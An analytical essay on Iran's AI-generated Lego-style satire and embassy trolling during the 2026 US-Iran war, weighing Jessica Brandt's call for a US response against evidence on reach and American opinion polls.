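# The muted US response to Iran's AI trolling during the 2026 war

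## The 2026 Iran war and Iran's turn to satire

The 2026 Iran war, which pits Iran against the United States and Israel, began on 28 February and had not formally ended by early December. While the two sides exchanged missiles, Iranian embassies, officials and sympathetic video makers mocked the United States online, often with cartoons made by generative AI, and drew hundreds of millions of views. On 25 May Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, argued in the New York Times that Washington had no strategy for answering them. Whether her criticism is fair depends partly on what the Iranians posted, which is hard to understand without knowing about the war.

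### From the February strikes to the December stalemate

The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region the same day. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to carry oil and gas out of the Gulf, and much of the diplomacy and humour since has been about the strait. *Timeline* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that a Guards naval commander claimed full control of it on 3 March. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, called on 12 March for keeping it closed. On 21 March President Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen it or face strikes on its energy infrastructure, then extended the deadline, first by five days and then by ten.

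This first and heaviest phase lasted 38 days. On 7 April (8 April in Iran), after warning that "a whole civilization will die tonight", Trump announced a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. Talks in Islamabad on 11 April failed, the US Navy began a blockade, and Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. Fighting flared again in early June. On 17 June, the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding. According to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), the memorandum formalised the ceasefire, ended the blockade, reopened the strait and gave Iran a broad waiver on oil sanctions. It also gave the two sides 60 days to reach a permanent agreement, with Iran's nuclear programme and the policing of the strait still to settle.

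The memorandum held for about three weeks. Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, the United States struck back, and on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over" at a NATO summit in Ankara. American forces hit 90 targets that night, their second straight night of strikes. Later in July, Iran stopped carrying out its side of the memorandum. The 60 days ran out on 17 August with no agreement, and Washington turned to new sanctions.

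Since then the two countries have been neither at peace nor in full-scale war. In early November Iran's talks with Qatari mediators produced altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). A week later Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported Trump's clearest hint yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. Nakhoul and Irish (2026) were more pessimistic in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, writing that each government was acting as though time favoured it and that former US negotiators thought fighting could resume before either found a way out. On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, occasional strikes, a renewed American blockade and a run of attacks on tankers.

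The mockery appears to have outlasted the heavy fighting. An American F-16 went down over the strait on 4 December, and the US military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, told reporters that the Americans had managed the feat themselves and that "it is only right that it be credited to them".

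### Embassies on X and Lego-style films

Baghaei's remark is an example of trolling, which is open mockery or provocation meant to draw attention and a reaction, not to deceive. During the war, Iranian trolling consisted of animated films and official posts on the social network X.

The official strand is also a form of public diplomacy, a government's open communication with the public of other countries. Embassies ordinarily use it to explain policy or promote their culture, but Iran's used it for jokes. On 8 April, with both governments claiming victory in the ceasefire, the Iranian embassy in South Africa posted a picture of the Iranian flag with the words "Say hello to the new world superpower." The Associated Press report *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) gave the post as an example of government accounts joining in with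 the video makers.

Another exchange came after Trump had spent weeks threatening to bomb Iran unless it opened the strait. An official Iranian account on X answered, "We've lost the keys." The joke treats the strait as a locked door and reduces a superpower's ultimatum to a visitor's attempt to get in. It also implies that Iran controls the strait, which is what Iran most wanted others to concede, because only the person in charge of a door can lose its keys. The line gave a spokesperson nothing to rebut. A solemn denial would have looked silly, and a louder threat would have invited another joke. The excuse may have been partly true. According to one press report in April, Iran had lost track of mines it had laid in the strait and could not fully reopen it.

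The films came from several accounts, of which Explosive Media became the best known. The Tehran-based group, called Akhbar Enfejari ("Explosive News") in Persian, started in 2025 with short Persian commentary clips that few people watched. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war, it switched to English-language AI animation in the style of the Lego films, aimed at Western viewers. Iranian government accounts had already posted Lego-style videos, as Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) pointed out, but Explosive Media's were more sophisticated and more carefully scripted.

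The switch to English mattered at least as much as the bricks. Iran's government had severely restricted the internet during a crackdown on protests earlier in the year, so Persian clips on global platforms had a limited audience at home, while English ones could reach Americans. Generative AI let a small team keep pace with the news, and by 10 April the group had released more than a dozen videos, roughly one every three days since the war began. Its members told McNeil they were Iranians working inside the country to disrupt Western control of the media, though one analyst doubted that anybody could upload such material from Iran without official cooperation.

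The makers of the cartoons knew American politics well, and referred to the bruise on Trump's right hand that had prompted rumours about his health, quarrels inside the MAGA movement, and the bad-tempered confirmation hearing of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. In one film an Iranian commander raps while Trump falls into a bullseye built from the "Epstein files", the US government's investigative records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. An animation circulating by 8 April shows an Iranian man grilling four American aircraft over a campfire like a kebab. Iranian forces had shot down an F-15E on 3 April, and the United States had lost more aircraft while searching for its crew.

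Some of the films are barely comic. *One Vengeance for All*, which Explosive Media released on 29 March, shows missiles dedicated to people the group counts as victims of the United States: Native Americans, prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship shot down in 1988. Statues of Trump and of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, then collapse. The group told Al Jazeera that the green and red in its animations follow Shia tradition, in which green stands for Husayn ibn Ali's fight for justice and red for the oppressor. Few American viewers are likely to have recognized this symbolism, so the group was evidently not making the films only for them.

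Members of the group were finishing their ceasefire film minutes after Trump announced on 7 April that there would be no attack that night, so they must have made much of it before the ceasefire. Ars Technica described a Trump figure plotting with Gulf leaders and throwing a chair at US generals, and Iranian officials pressing a big red button labelled "back to the stone age". The label echoes Trump's promise on 1 April to blast Iran "back to the Stone Ages". The Lego Trump also eats a taco, a reference to "TACO", or "Trump Always Chickens Out", a taunt Americans had used since the tariff threats of 2025. The group was thus using an American insult to explain the ceasefire to Americans, and after two postponed deadlines in March it could easily have predicted that the taunt would fit. It also wrote, more bluntly, "IRAN WON!"

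Commentators soon began using the word "slopaganda", which means political propaganda made cheaply and in bulk with generative AI. The philosophers Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz coined it in 2025, using Trump's own AI images as their example. The term only partly fits Explosive Media, which uses cheap tools and produces its work quickly. The propaganda scholar Emma Briant objected that the term undersells "highly sophisticated" work. The ceasefire film supports her objection, since "slop" suggests little effort and the film plainly took a lot.

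### Satire and deception

Fake images and videos of the war circulated in the same weeks as the satire. An AI-generated video showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, and it fooled Trump until a general explained that the ship was undamaged. Another showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai burning while crowds fled. The state-linked *Tehran Times* published an AI image that exaggerated real damage to the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Without using AI, people also passed off video-game footage, and old footage of explosions in Ukraine and China, as the current war. Not all of the fakes came from governments. X's head of product said that a man in Pakistan had hacked 31 accounts, given them names like "Iran War Monitor" and filled them with AI war videos.

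One way to tell the two kinds of video apart is by whether they keep their effect once viewers learn how they were made. The burning carrier video loses all of its effect, but the Lego Trump video still works because nobody mistook a plastic figure for the president.

The use of AI does not by itself determine whether a video is satire. Early in the war, Prime Minister Netanyahu released a video urging Iranians to overthrow their government, using AI to make him appear to speak Persian. Although the voice was synthetic, Netanyahu was the real speaker and the message was his own.

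Deception and satire require different responses. A government or platform can respond to a fake by publishing the truth, labeling the clip, taking it down or stopping the poster from profiting. On 3 March, X said it would cut off payments for 90 days to any account that posted AI images of armed conflict without disclosing how it had made them. Such measures address deception, but they work badly when the checkers are unreliable, and X's own chatbot, Grok, was wrongly identifying some fakes as real. Viewers already know that a Lego film is artificial, so a label adds nothing. A government can ignore mockery or reply to it, mostly through counter-messaging, which means issuing its own messages to weaken or displace the opponent's. If it replies, it has to compete for attention with funnier opponents.

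The line between satire and disinformation blurs in places, especially in posts about the school at Minab. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in that town and killed at least 165 people, most of them young girls. Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. By 11 March, according to the New York Times, US military investigators had traced the strike to an American Tomahawk missile, though their inquiry was still open. One widely shared Lego clip shows Trump and Netanyahu sitting beside Satan, then Trump firing a rocket at Iran, then the aftermath of a strike on a girls' school. The scene with Satan was plainly invented, but the clip's central accusation matched the investigators' finding. Iran's embassy in Austria responded to the same strike with a fabricated image of a child's bloodstained backpack lying in rubble, while other Iranian embassies were posting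 jokes. Satire and disinformation therefore couldn't be separated by account, and each post had to be checked individually.

Hidden authorship is a separate problem. A covert influence operation tries to sway opinion while concealing who is behind it, whether its content is false, true or merely rude. A network of accounts that pose as ordinary Americans while spreading jokes on a government's behalf would qualify even if every joke were harmless, but an embassy posting the same jokes under its own name would not. Exposing the sponsor can damage a covert operation but has no effect on an embassy that has already signed its posts. Explosive Media is harder to classify because it put its own name on its films, but its members stayed anonymous and presented themselves as independent of the state.

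## The New York Times essay that called for a US answer

Before she criticised Washington's response to Iran, Jessica Brandt ran the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that coordinates federal work against foreign interference in elections. She became its first full director in late 2023, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. According to her profile at the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where she is now a senior fellow, the centre worked out under her how to apply the intelligence agencies' forensic tools to AI-generated influence campaigns, and it shared more with the public in 2024 than in any earlier election. She left the centre in 2025. Her work there had largely been to spot fakes and name hidden sponsors, which she now argued was of little use against Iran's jokes.

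The New York Times published Brandt's essay on 25 May 2026 as "Iran Is Trolling Us and We're Not Doing Anything About It". DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reprinted it under a headline that called the American response "muted", a word Brandt doesn't use in the text. She argues that Washington has no strategy for this kind of trolling, but she doesn't quite claim that the United States did nothing. She credits Secretary of State Marco Rubio with the right instinct for telling embassies in March to push back against foreign propaganda.

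Lacking a strategy is a different charge from being muted, since a government can post often without a strategy or stay quiet on purpose. Brandt doesn't mention the White House's own posts about the war, which had included clips from the video game *Call of Duty* and SpongeBob memes, according to *What to learn from Iran's outperformance in its meme war* (2026) in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's publication.

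### Why the existing tools do not fit

Policymakers worried about AI and foreign influence have mostly prepared for deepfakes, the cloned voices and fabricated videos that pass for real. Brandt accepts that deepfakes are still an urgent problem but puts the Lego films in another category, writing that "no one is being deceived because deception isn't the point." In her opening example, a Lego Trump fires missiles at Iran's power grid, has a nightmare, and ends up crying on the floor with a taco and the ceasefire papers.

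She then rules out the available tools. The government fights covert campaigns by exposing and sanctioning the people behind them, but Brandt considers Iran's satire neither hidden nor illicit. It fights deepfakes with labels and watermarks (marks that identify a file as AI-made), but the Lego films don't pretend to be authentic. She thinks traditional public diplomacy, by which she means education campaigns and formal statements of outrage, moves too slowly to compete with propaganda that looks like entertainment and spreads like a meme.

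This argument is most convincing for embassy posts, which carry their sponsor's name. When Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilization and set an evening deadline, one Iranian embassy replied on X that "8PM is not so good" and asked whether he could change it to early afternoon or the small hours.

Brandt's reason for setting exposure aside holds fully only for Iranian officials, but the essay treats them and "pro-Iran influencers" as one phenomenon. Explosive Media claimed to be independent, yet its representative later described the Iranian regime as "a customer". The Strategist adds that some people attribute the same videos to the Revayat-e Fath Institute, which has links to the Revolutionary Guards. If the state was paying for films that an apparently independent group signed, there was something to expose. Exposure might not have achieved much, because a viewer who laughs at the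 Lego Trump may not care who paid for the video.

Her statement that the satire is "not disinformation" is also too simple. The Lego-style videos contain both disinformation and antisemitic tropes, according to *Iran's AI memes are reaching people who don't follow the news*, an article The African Mirror reprinted from the academic news site The Conversation. Fact-checkers can't check a cartoon president's tears, but they can correct a cartoon's false claims about who did what in the war, though the ridicule will remain.

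Brandt's complaint about slow public diplomacy identifies a fault in American habits rather than a limit on what public diplomacy can do. An embassy can post a quick reply whenever its staff have permission, as Iran's embassies did throughout the spring. One of her remedies is faster and wittier public diplomacy.

### What Brandt asked for in May

Brandt ends the essay by calling for the big American AI companies to publish regular reports on the threats they detect, as many large social media companies already do. She also wants a public diplomacy strategy that recognises trolling as a threat, tracks campaigns in real time and answers them with messages that are themselves "clever, shareable and fluent in the cultural idiom" of the audience.

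Brandt's recommendation of company reports fits poorly with the rest of her argument, because the reports are largely a means of exposure, which she dismisses as irrelevant to open satire. They make more sense as preparation for something other than Lego films. Her example is that Chinese firms specialising in influence campaigns may be feeding details of their tools and strategies into American language models. A good part of the case for acting therefore rests on China.

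### China and the GoLaxy documents

Brandt describes China as wealthier and more capable than Iran but "surprisingly bad at the online propaganda game". She fears that China is learning from Iran's success. As evidence, she cites internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. She writes that they suggest Beijing "may already be considering experimenting with" tools that follow American debates and the arguments of individual Americans. If China combined such tools with AI that produces culturally fluent material in bulk, it could target its campaigns much more precisely.

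Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson revealed the documents in August 2025, and their institute has since opened the pair's archive of them, *The GoLaxy Documents*. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The documents describe the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which is meant to collect posts from Chinese and Western platforms, profile the people who wrote them, and quickly produce replies that support Beijing's views. GoLaxy claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It also tracked more than 2,000 other American public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters.

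The documents are much weaker evidence of what GoLaxy has achieved. Former US officials told the Times that they had seen no sign of the company running influence operations in the United States. One of its campaigns, which used fake Facebook accounts to build support for China's Covid lockdowns, seems to have made little difference. GoLaxy denies building bot networks or psychological profiling tools. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, considers the company important but wondered whether it could do what it advertised. "Information operations are harder than they sound," he said. Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they reveal little about the company's current work. Language models have improved enormously since then, so GoLaxy may be more capable now.

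A bigger difficulty for Brandt's argument is that GoLaxy's method is close to the opposite of trolling. In their essay, available in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), Goldstein and Benson warned of propaganda "designed not to shock, but to slip silently into our everyday digital discussions", delivered by AI personas that like posts, leave comments and hold conversations while passing for real people. The familiar tools do fit a covert influence operation like this, so they asked the Pentagon to target the networks and the FBI to help platforms identify the false personas.

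The profiling could still help a satirist choose which quarrels to exploit, but Explosive Media seems to have found them by following American news.

Brandt could have found better evidence in what Chinese state media were already publishing. In February 2026 the news agency Xinhua released an AI-generated music video about Trump's threat to take over Greenland, in which a bald eagle in military uniform sings that it will get anything it wants. In March it posted a clip of an eagle caging small birds for their own security. An Associated Press report in Newsday described both, along with a five-minute martial arts animation about the Iran war from the state broadcaster CCTV. In that film a white eagle's army attacks a group of Persian cats, who lose their leader and close a vital trade route. Chen explained in *White eagles and Persian cats* that the route runs through the Golden Flow Valley,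 the source of a precious "black iron essence".

China was using toy figures to mock the United States years before Iran's wartime videos. On 29 April 2020, Xinhua mocked the American response to the coronavirus in a film with Lego-like figures. Quartz covered the film in *Chinese propaganda video mocks US response to coronavirus crisis*.

These clips lack Iran's familiarity with American life. CCTV's film was a hit in China, but it reached English speakers only after an X user reposted it with subtitles, drawing more than a million views in a few days. Americans will recognise the eagle, but the martial arts world belongs to Chinese popular culture, and nothing in the film is as pointed for an American viewer as the taco. Brandt mainly worries that AI will supply the missing fluency. That seems plausible because current models easily handle American slang and pop culture, but neither the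 GoLaxy documents nor the Chinese cartoons show that it has happened.

### The June article and the missing jokes

Brandt returned to the subject on 10 June in a longer piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*. Brandt kept the diagnosis from May but was much more worried about how hard it is to answer the trolling. A rebuttal doesn't work, because "you can't fact-check a joke". The format also rewards underdogs, and the United States cannot credibly claim to be one. A country being bombed looks brave when it teases its attacker, but the attacker looks like a bully if it makes the same joke. An angry reply could also make Washington look "intimidated by a bunch of plastic toys".

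She also attributed part of Iran's success to conditions Iran hadn't created. The United States was using up its soft power, the ability to attract others without force or payment, faster than it was replacing it. Americans were already divided over race, the relationship with Israel and the Epstein files. Those divisions gave Iran its material and made it harder for Americans to agree on a response.

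The article sets Washington four tasks:

- Understand the threat in real time. Government needs to keep its capacity for analysis, and AI companies need to report more, because they can see hostile users debugging code, writing promotional material and even drafting performance reviews about their campaigns.
- Disrupt the covert parts of Iran's network through exposure, sanctions, cyber operations and enforcement by platforms. Brandt's precedent is the 2018 midterm elections, when US Cyber Command reportedly knocked a Russian troll farm offline for a few days. She expects such measures to buy time, not to end the problem.
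- Use truthful information to publicise the brutality of Iranian repression, which could weaken the regime at home and its appeal abroad.
- Rebuild America's publicly funded broadcasting overseas and, over time, its soft power. She wants these outlets to carry criticism of the United States too.

Brandt rejects covert American influence campaigns anywhere. She thinks the United States is bad at them and that they damage the belief in objective truth on which democracy depends. She also expects every one of them to be exposed eventually, and the harm to outweigh any short-term gain.

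In the second task, Brandt corrects the weak point in the May essay by separating officials who joke openly from networks that hide their origin. She also keeps the May proposals for reports from AI companies and real-time tracking. None of the four tasks includes the clever, shareable replies proposed in May, and what she writes about underdogs and plastic toys amounts to a case against them.

Brandt doesn't say she changed her mind. She mentions that she had pointed out the problem in the Times essay, but doesn't repeat that part of her solution. She may have counted the replies as part of publicising repression, since a true account of a dictatorship can also be funny. On a plain reading, though, she dropped the idea, which makes the June article more consistent. If the format favours underdogs and makes a superpower look foolish for reacting, the superpower has little reason to respond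 with jokes of its own.

Most of the remaining proposals predate Iran's AI trolling. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Strategy for US Public Diplomacy in the Age of Disinformation* (September 2023), Brandt and two colleagues urged Washington to "harness truthful information." They reasoned that autocrats face few constraints on lying, so a democracy should compete where it has the advantage.

The essay's proposals are a sensible way to fight liars, but they are less obviously an answer to a joke like "We've lost the keys". Publicising Iranian repression changes the subject, which may well be wise, and rebuilding soft power would take years. Neither gives an American spokesperson a way to respond on the day an Iranian embassy posts a joke.

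### Whether the gap called for a response

Brandt makes a good case that the existing tools don't fit open satire. Her argument for action relies on the general rule that whenever adversaries have a tool for advancing their interests at American expense, "Washington should have a robust strategy for countering its effects". But she has little evidence of effects. She cites reach, including some 900 million views for official Iranian accounts on X in the first 50 days, and in June she conceded that reach is not necessarily a sign of persuasion. The Associated Press had also reported in April, in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Pro-Iran groups have used AI to troll Trump*, that it wasn't clear how much influence the memes had. Without some idea of the harm, officials can't judge how much effort a response deserves or whether it has worked.

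Other critics shared her impression that America was losing. In *America is losing the information war with Iran*, De Caro (2026) argued from the political right in August that the United States could smash Iran's military "piece by piece" and was still losing the argument in Iran, at home and around the world. That suggests the worry wasn't simply a way of attacking Trump, though it doesn't show that anybody had changed their mind about the war.

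A sceptic could also argue that the tools may have failed because there is no deception for a democratic government to correct. The trolling makes fun of the president, which American comedians do every night.

Brandt can reasonably reply that governments argue their case all the time, even when no one has been deceived. None of her remedies for open satire would take a joke down. They are compatible even with the position of Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, who that same month rejected accusations that the administration was ineffective against misinformation and hateful content. Rogers said there shouldn't be "a centralized thumb on the scale", according to Jewish Insider's *Public diplomacy head Sarah Rogers touts Trump admin's balance of free speech* (2026). Her answer doesn't address Brandt's complaint about satire, but a government can accept her principle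 and still tell jokes or publish facts about Iranian prisons.

The choice of audience is a more serious problem. Brandt writes that Iran wants to damage America's standing abroad and make Americans more reluctant to fight. Public diplomacy is directed at foreigners, so it could help only with the first aim. Americans who disliked the war had plenty of reasons of their own, and persuading them to support it was a job for ordinary domestic politics. Calling that persuasion a defence against foreign influence would risk treating opponents of the war as Iran's dupes.

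Even if the United States needed to respond, it may not have had a good response available. The Strategist advised middle powers to ask whether they could withstand a campaign like Iran's, rather than whether they could run one. For the United States, withstanding it might have meant following the jokes closely, acting against any hidden networks and otherwise not responding to the mockery. Although deliberate, that strategy would have looked muted from the outside.

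The best argument for Brandt's position is that by the time researchers can show that a new kind of propaganda changes minds, a richer government than Iran's may be using it. This is a good reason to track campaigns and ask AI companies for regular reports, both of which would help against covert operations even if the satire turned out to be harmless. It is a much weaker reason for an official campaign of witty replies, which could make the United States look rattled and give Iran's video makers something new to mock.

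## How far the satire reached and whether it persuaded

Iran's satire drew a huge audience in the spring of 2026, though nobody knows how many people saw it. It probably changed few American minds about the war, because Americans with an opinion already opposed the war by about three to two before Explosive Media released its first English-language film.

### Official accounts on X

Brandt's figure of some 900 million views evidently comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. In *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, ISD analysts Sikora and Bodnar (2026) studied about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian diplomats and government bodies, comparing the 50 days before the war with its first 50 days, which ended on 18 April. The totals below are theirs, and the ratios and averages are calculated from those totals.

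| | 50 days before | First 50 days of war | Growth | Per post before | Per post in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8× | | |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16× | 5,200 | 22,400 |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | 33× | 63 | 550 |
| Shares | 4.3 million | 76 million | 18× | 410 | 1,900 |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | 4.6× | 18 | 22 |

Iranian officials posted almost four times as often as before, and their average post drew slightly more than four times as many views. Multiplied together, those changes give the sixteenfold rise in views, so extra posting mattered about as much as extra popularity. (Sikora and Bodnar describe the rise as fourteenfold, which doesn't match their own totals.)

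Only likes grew more than thirtyfold. Shares fell short of that, and comments fell far short, though later accounts have sometimes applied the figure to engagement as a whole. Likes per thousand views rose from 12 to about 25, which suggests that people preferred the new style, but sympathy for a country under bombardment could have had the same effect.

The share totals look odd. They imply that people shared these posts more than three times as often as they liked them, yet the most-liked post of the war had 216,000 likes, nearly 400 times the average, while the most-shared had only 46,000 shares, 24 times the average. Reposts may be the cause. When an embassy reposted the foreign minister, the software may have credited the embassy with all the shares of the minister's post but none of its likes, which would have counted the same shares many times. The totals for views and likes are safer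 to use.

Two hundred posts passed a million views during the war, compared with two in the earlier period. They made up half a percent of the posts but drew more than a fifth of the views. Iran's embassy in Tajikistan had the most-viewed post, an AI video in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire, with 24.1 million views. "We've lost the keys", from the embassy in Zimbabwe, had 6.9 million. The embassy in South Africa got 8.8 million for a clip of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of a 1980s pop song, but a German content creator had made it.

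*Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* gives a second count, covering only embassies and consulates. It was published by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran. From 28 February to 10 May, the 98 accounts it studied published 42,600 posts and received 597 million views and 23.2 million engagements, which include clicks as well as likes and comments. Engagement was 80 times higher than in the 72 days before the war.

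The embassies' total is much smaller than ISD's, even though ASL19 counted for three weeks longer. ISD's list also included politicians such as the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf. If the two groups counted views the same way, accounts other than the embassies and consulates must have drawn at least a third of ISD's 896 million views. The popular image of a joke war run by embassies therefore omits the senior officials who drew a good part of the audience.

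Both counts are limited because X records a view when a post appears on somebody's screen. One person can produce hundreds of views, and many people scroll past the post. Neither count shows how many viewers were American.

### The Lego-style films and the billion views

Explosive Media's films spread mainly outside X. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that monitors foreign disinformation, estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide watched the Lego-style videos in March 2026, with TikTok well ahead of the other platforms. Elsewhere the report calls the same number "83 million total views", which would count someone who watched six films six times. RRM Canada probably added up views, since platforms usually publish those, in which case the number of people would be lower.

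RRM Canada also thinks that 200 million users probably saw at least one of the videos that month. It reasons that the surviving counts are too low because platforms often took the videos down. That is a fair reason to raise the estimate, but the report doesn't explain why it should more than double. The lower figure is still very large for a group that had almost no audience in February. Accounts in Russia or Iran generated only about 4% of the total, so the two countries' state media did little to keep the videos circulating. News organisations gave some help, including GB News, a British channel, which shared one on TikTok, where it did well.

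The figure of a billion views that often appears beside the Lego films refers to posts by two networks of X accounts, not to the films. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) names the networks BRICS4CLICKS, with 23 accounts and 772 million views in the war's first month, and Verified4War, with 18 accounts and 370 million views. Most of the accounts posed as news outlets, and one at the centre of Verified4War had changed its name 69 times. Iranian embassies shared some BRICS4CLICKS posts, but ISD found no further evidence that a state backed either network, and couldn't tell whether the people running them wanted money or believed in the cause.

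Many of the networks' posts were deception rather than satire, including AI footage of captured American soldiers, claims that Iran had kidnapped the crew of a B-2 bomber, and rumours that Netanyahu was dead. The networks also shared some Lego-style clips. The billion views are therefore mainly evidence of how widely false war news was viewed on X, and only slight evidence of the satire's reach.

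Other reports have blurred the distinction. RRM Canada cites ISD for a billion views of "Iran's broader AI-driven operations", and gives Minecraft and Pixar-style cartoons as examples. The African Mirror credits the Lego-style campaign with "billions of views". Adding the separate counts would not support that claim, because the accounts reposted one another, so the same views would be counted more than once.

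### American opinion of the war

No pollster seems to have published the best test of persuasion, a survey that recorded who had watched the films and then followed the same people's views of the war. The nearest equivalent is about Trump's own AI videos. YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* reports that 36% of Americans said they had already seen the one in which the president dumps sewage on protesters from a fighter jet. Any single Iranian film probably reached fewer Americans than the president's own video did.

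The dates of ordinary polls are more helpful. Ipsos' *More Americans disapprove than approve of U.S. strikes against Iran* (2026) covers a poll conducted with Reuters on 28 February and 1 March, the first weekend of the war and almost a week before Explosive Media's first English film. The poll found 27% of Americans in favour of the strikes, 43% against and about three in ten unsure.

By 22 March, after two weeks of Lego films, a CBS News and YouGov poll had 60% against the war and 40% in favour, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*. Among people who gave an opinion on the first weekend, 61% were already against. The total share against the war was 17 points higher in the second result, but that result has no category for the unsure. The undecided seem to have split in much the same way as everybody else, as one would expect if the films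 had no effect.

Support for the war had stayed below 40% since the first strikes, unlike support in the opening months of other recent conflicts, The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reported in July. Americans usually rally behind a president at the start of a war, but they did not this time, according to the University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026), a review of the polling published in August. AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) found in late July that 64% thought the war was not worth fighting and 33% thought it was. A month later, Lange (2026), in *Trump's approval holds at record low*, reported the lowest approval of the war since its early days.

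Engagement with the embassies' posts peaked in early April, while Trump was threatening Iranian infrastructure. Support for the war was weaker in August than in April, after the June memorandum collapsed and American forces resumed their strikes. If the jokes were driving opinion, support should have been lowest closer to the April peak in engagement.

Polls showed mixed American views on the use of force. In November, 71% wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict (Lange, 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump’s Iran war*). Yet RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) reported on 3 December that a majority wanted to expand the air campaign, even as approval of the war slipped. Only part of the public seems to agree with the message of Iran's satire that America is beaten and should go home.

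One poll offers weak evidence that the films persuaded viewers. *Media Consumption and Views on the Iran War* (Toufanian and Harty, 2026) grouped registered voters by the platforms they used every day. Daily X users supported the war by 48% to 46%, while daily users of TikTok, where the Lego films did best, opposed it by 53% to 37%. The two groups were about equally young, so age can't explain the gap, but politics probably can, since X has moved to the right. The interviews took place on 12–16 March, within ten days of the first English film, which left the films little time to have an effect that large.

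The same poll found that people who wait for the news to come to them opposed the war by 50% to 35%, and were less sure of their views than people who seek out news. The Strategist argues that Iran's format reaches people with no firm opinion who might never see its message in conventional news. If the films had any effect, it was most likely among these people. The effect would be hard to see in national polls, because a poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points. If the films turned 2% of Americans against the war, the change would be too small to detect.

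### Fuel prices, casualties and the president's own posts

Americans had reasons besides Iran's satire to dislike the war, including fuel prices. On the first weekend, 45% told Reuters/Ipsos they would be less likely to support the campaign if fuel prices rose, according to Blaze News' *GOP voters' lukewarm support for Iran strikes significantly lower than past conflicts*. Iran then closed the strait and prices surged. By late July, most Americans told AP-NORC that gas prices were causing them stress.

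Support for the war also depended on casualties. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of Republicans said they would be less likely to back the war if it killed or injured American troops, The Jerusalem Post reported. The war went on to kill 18 American troops and cost at least $37.5 billion, according to The New Arab's *Just 35% of Americans approve of the US-Israeli war on Iran*.

Most Americans also said that Trump had not clearly explained the war's goals. The share was 66% in May, and FOX 29's *1 in 3 Americans support Iran war, new poll shows* put it at 69% in late July, including four in ten Republicans. The lack of a clear explanation may have helped Iran's video makers, who offered a simple and insulting one of their own, but it would have hurt support for the war even without their videos.

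The effect of Trump's posts is the hardest to separate from the effect of Iran's. YouGov's *Most Americans approve of the U.S. ceasefire with Iran* (2026) describes an April survey in which more people disapproved than approved of each of the six Trump statements about the war they were shown. The least popular was the post of 5 April announcing "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day, all wrapped up in one". Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe seems to have been answering that post when it wrote that Iran had lost the keys. Because the threat was unpopular with Americans and also gave the embassy its best material, jokes could easily have gone viral while support fell, without one causing the other.

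Iranian accounts also constantly claimed that Trump had started the war to distract from the Epstein files. Most Americans came to believe this was at least part of the reason, but Raw Story's *Stunning poll reveals what Americans think of Trump's Iran war* shows that a majority already believed it when Data for Progress asked in March. Toufanian and Harty found that 51% of viewers of the liberal channel MS NOW put it among Trump's top three reasons, compared with 26% of Fox News viewers. Ordinary partisanship would produce that gap even without Iran's posts.

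### Experiments on satire and AI video

Experiments can isolate the effect of a video in a way polls can't, because researchers decide who sees it. None of the experiments below tested Iran's films, so they indicate only what to expect from similar material.

The broadest evidence is about satirical news such as *The Daily Show*. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) combined 70 experiments with 22,969 participants. People enjoyed satire more than regular news, but they were also more inclined to discount the message, roughly by deciding that it was only a joke. There was limited evidence that satire persuades in general. It worked better when it attacked people or organisations rather than issues, which favours Iran's mockery of Trump as a Lego figure, but it worked less well online, where Iran's trolling took place, than on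 television. Satire also had stronger effects on Republicans than on other voters, which is mildly encouraging for Iran because Republicans were the Americans whose support Trump most needed.

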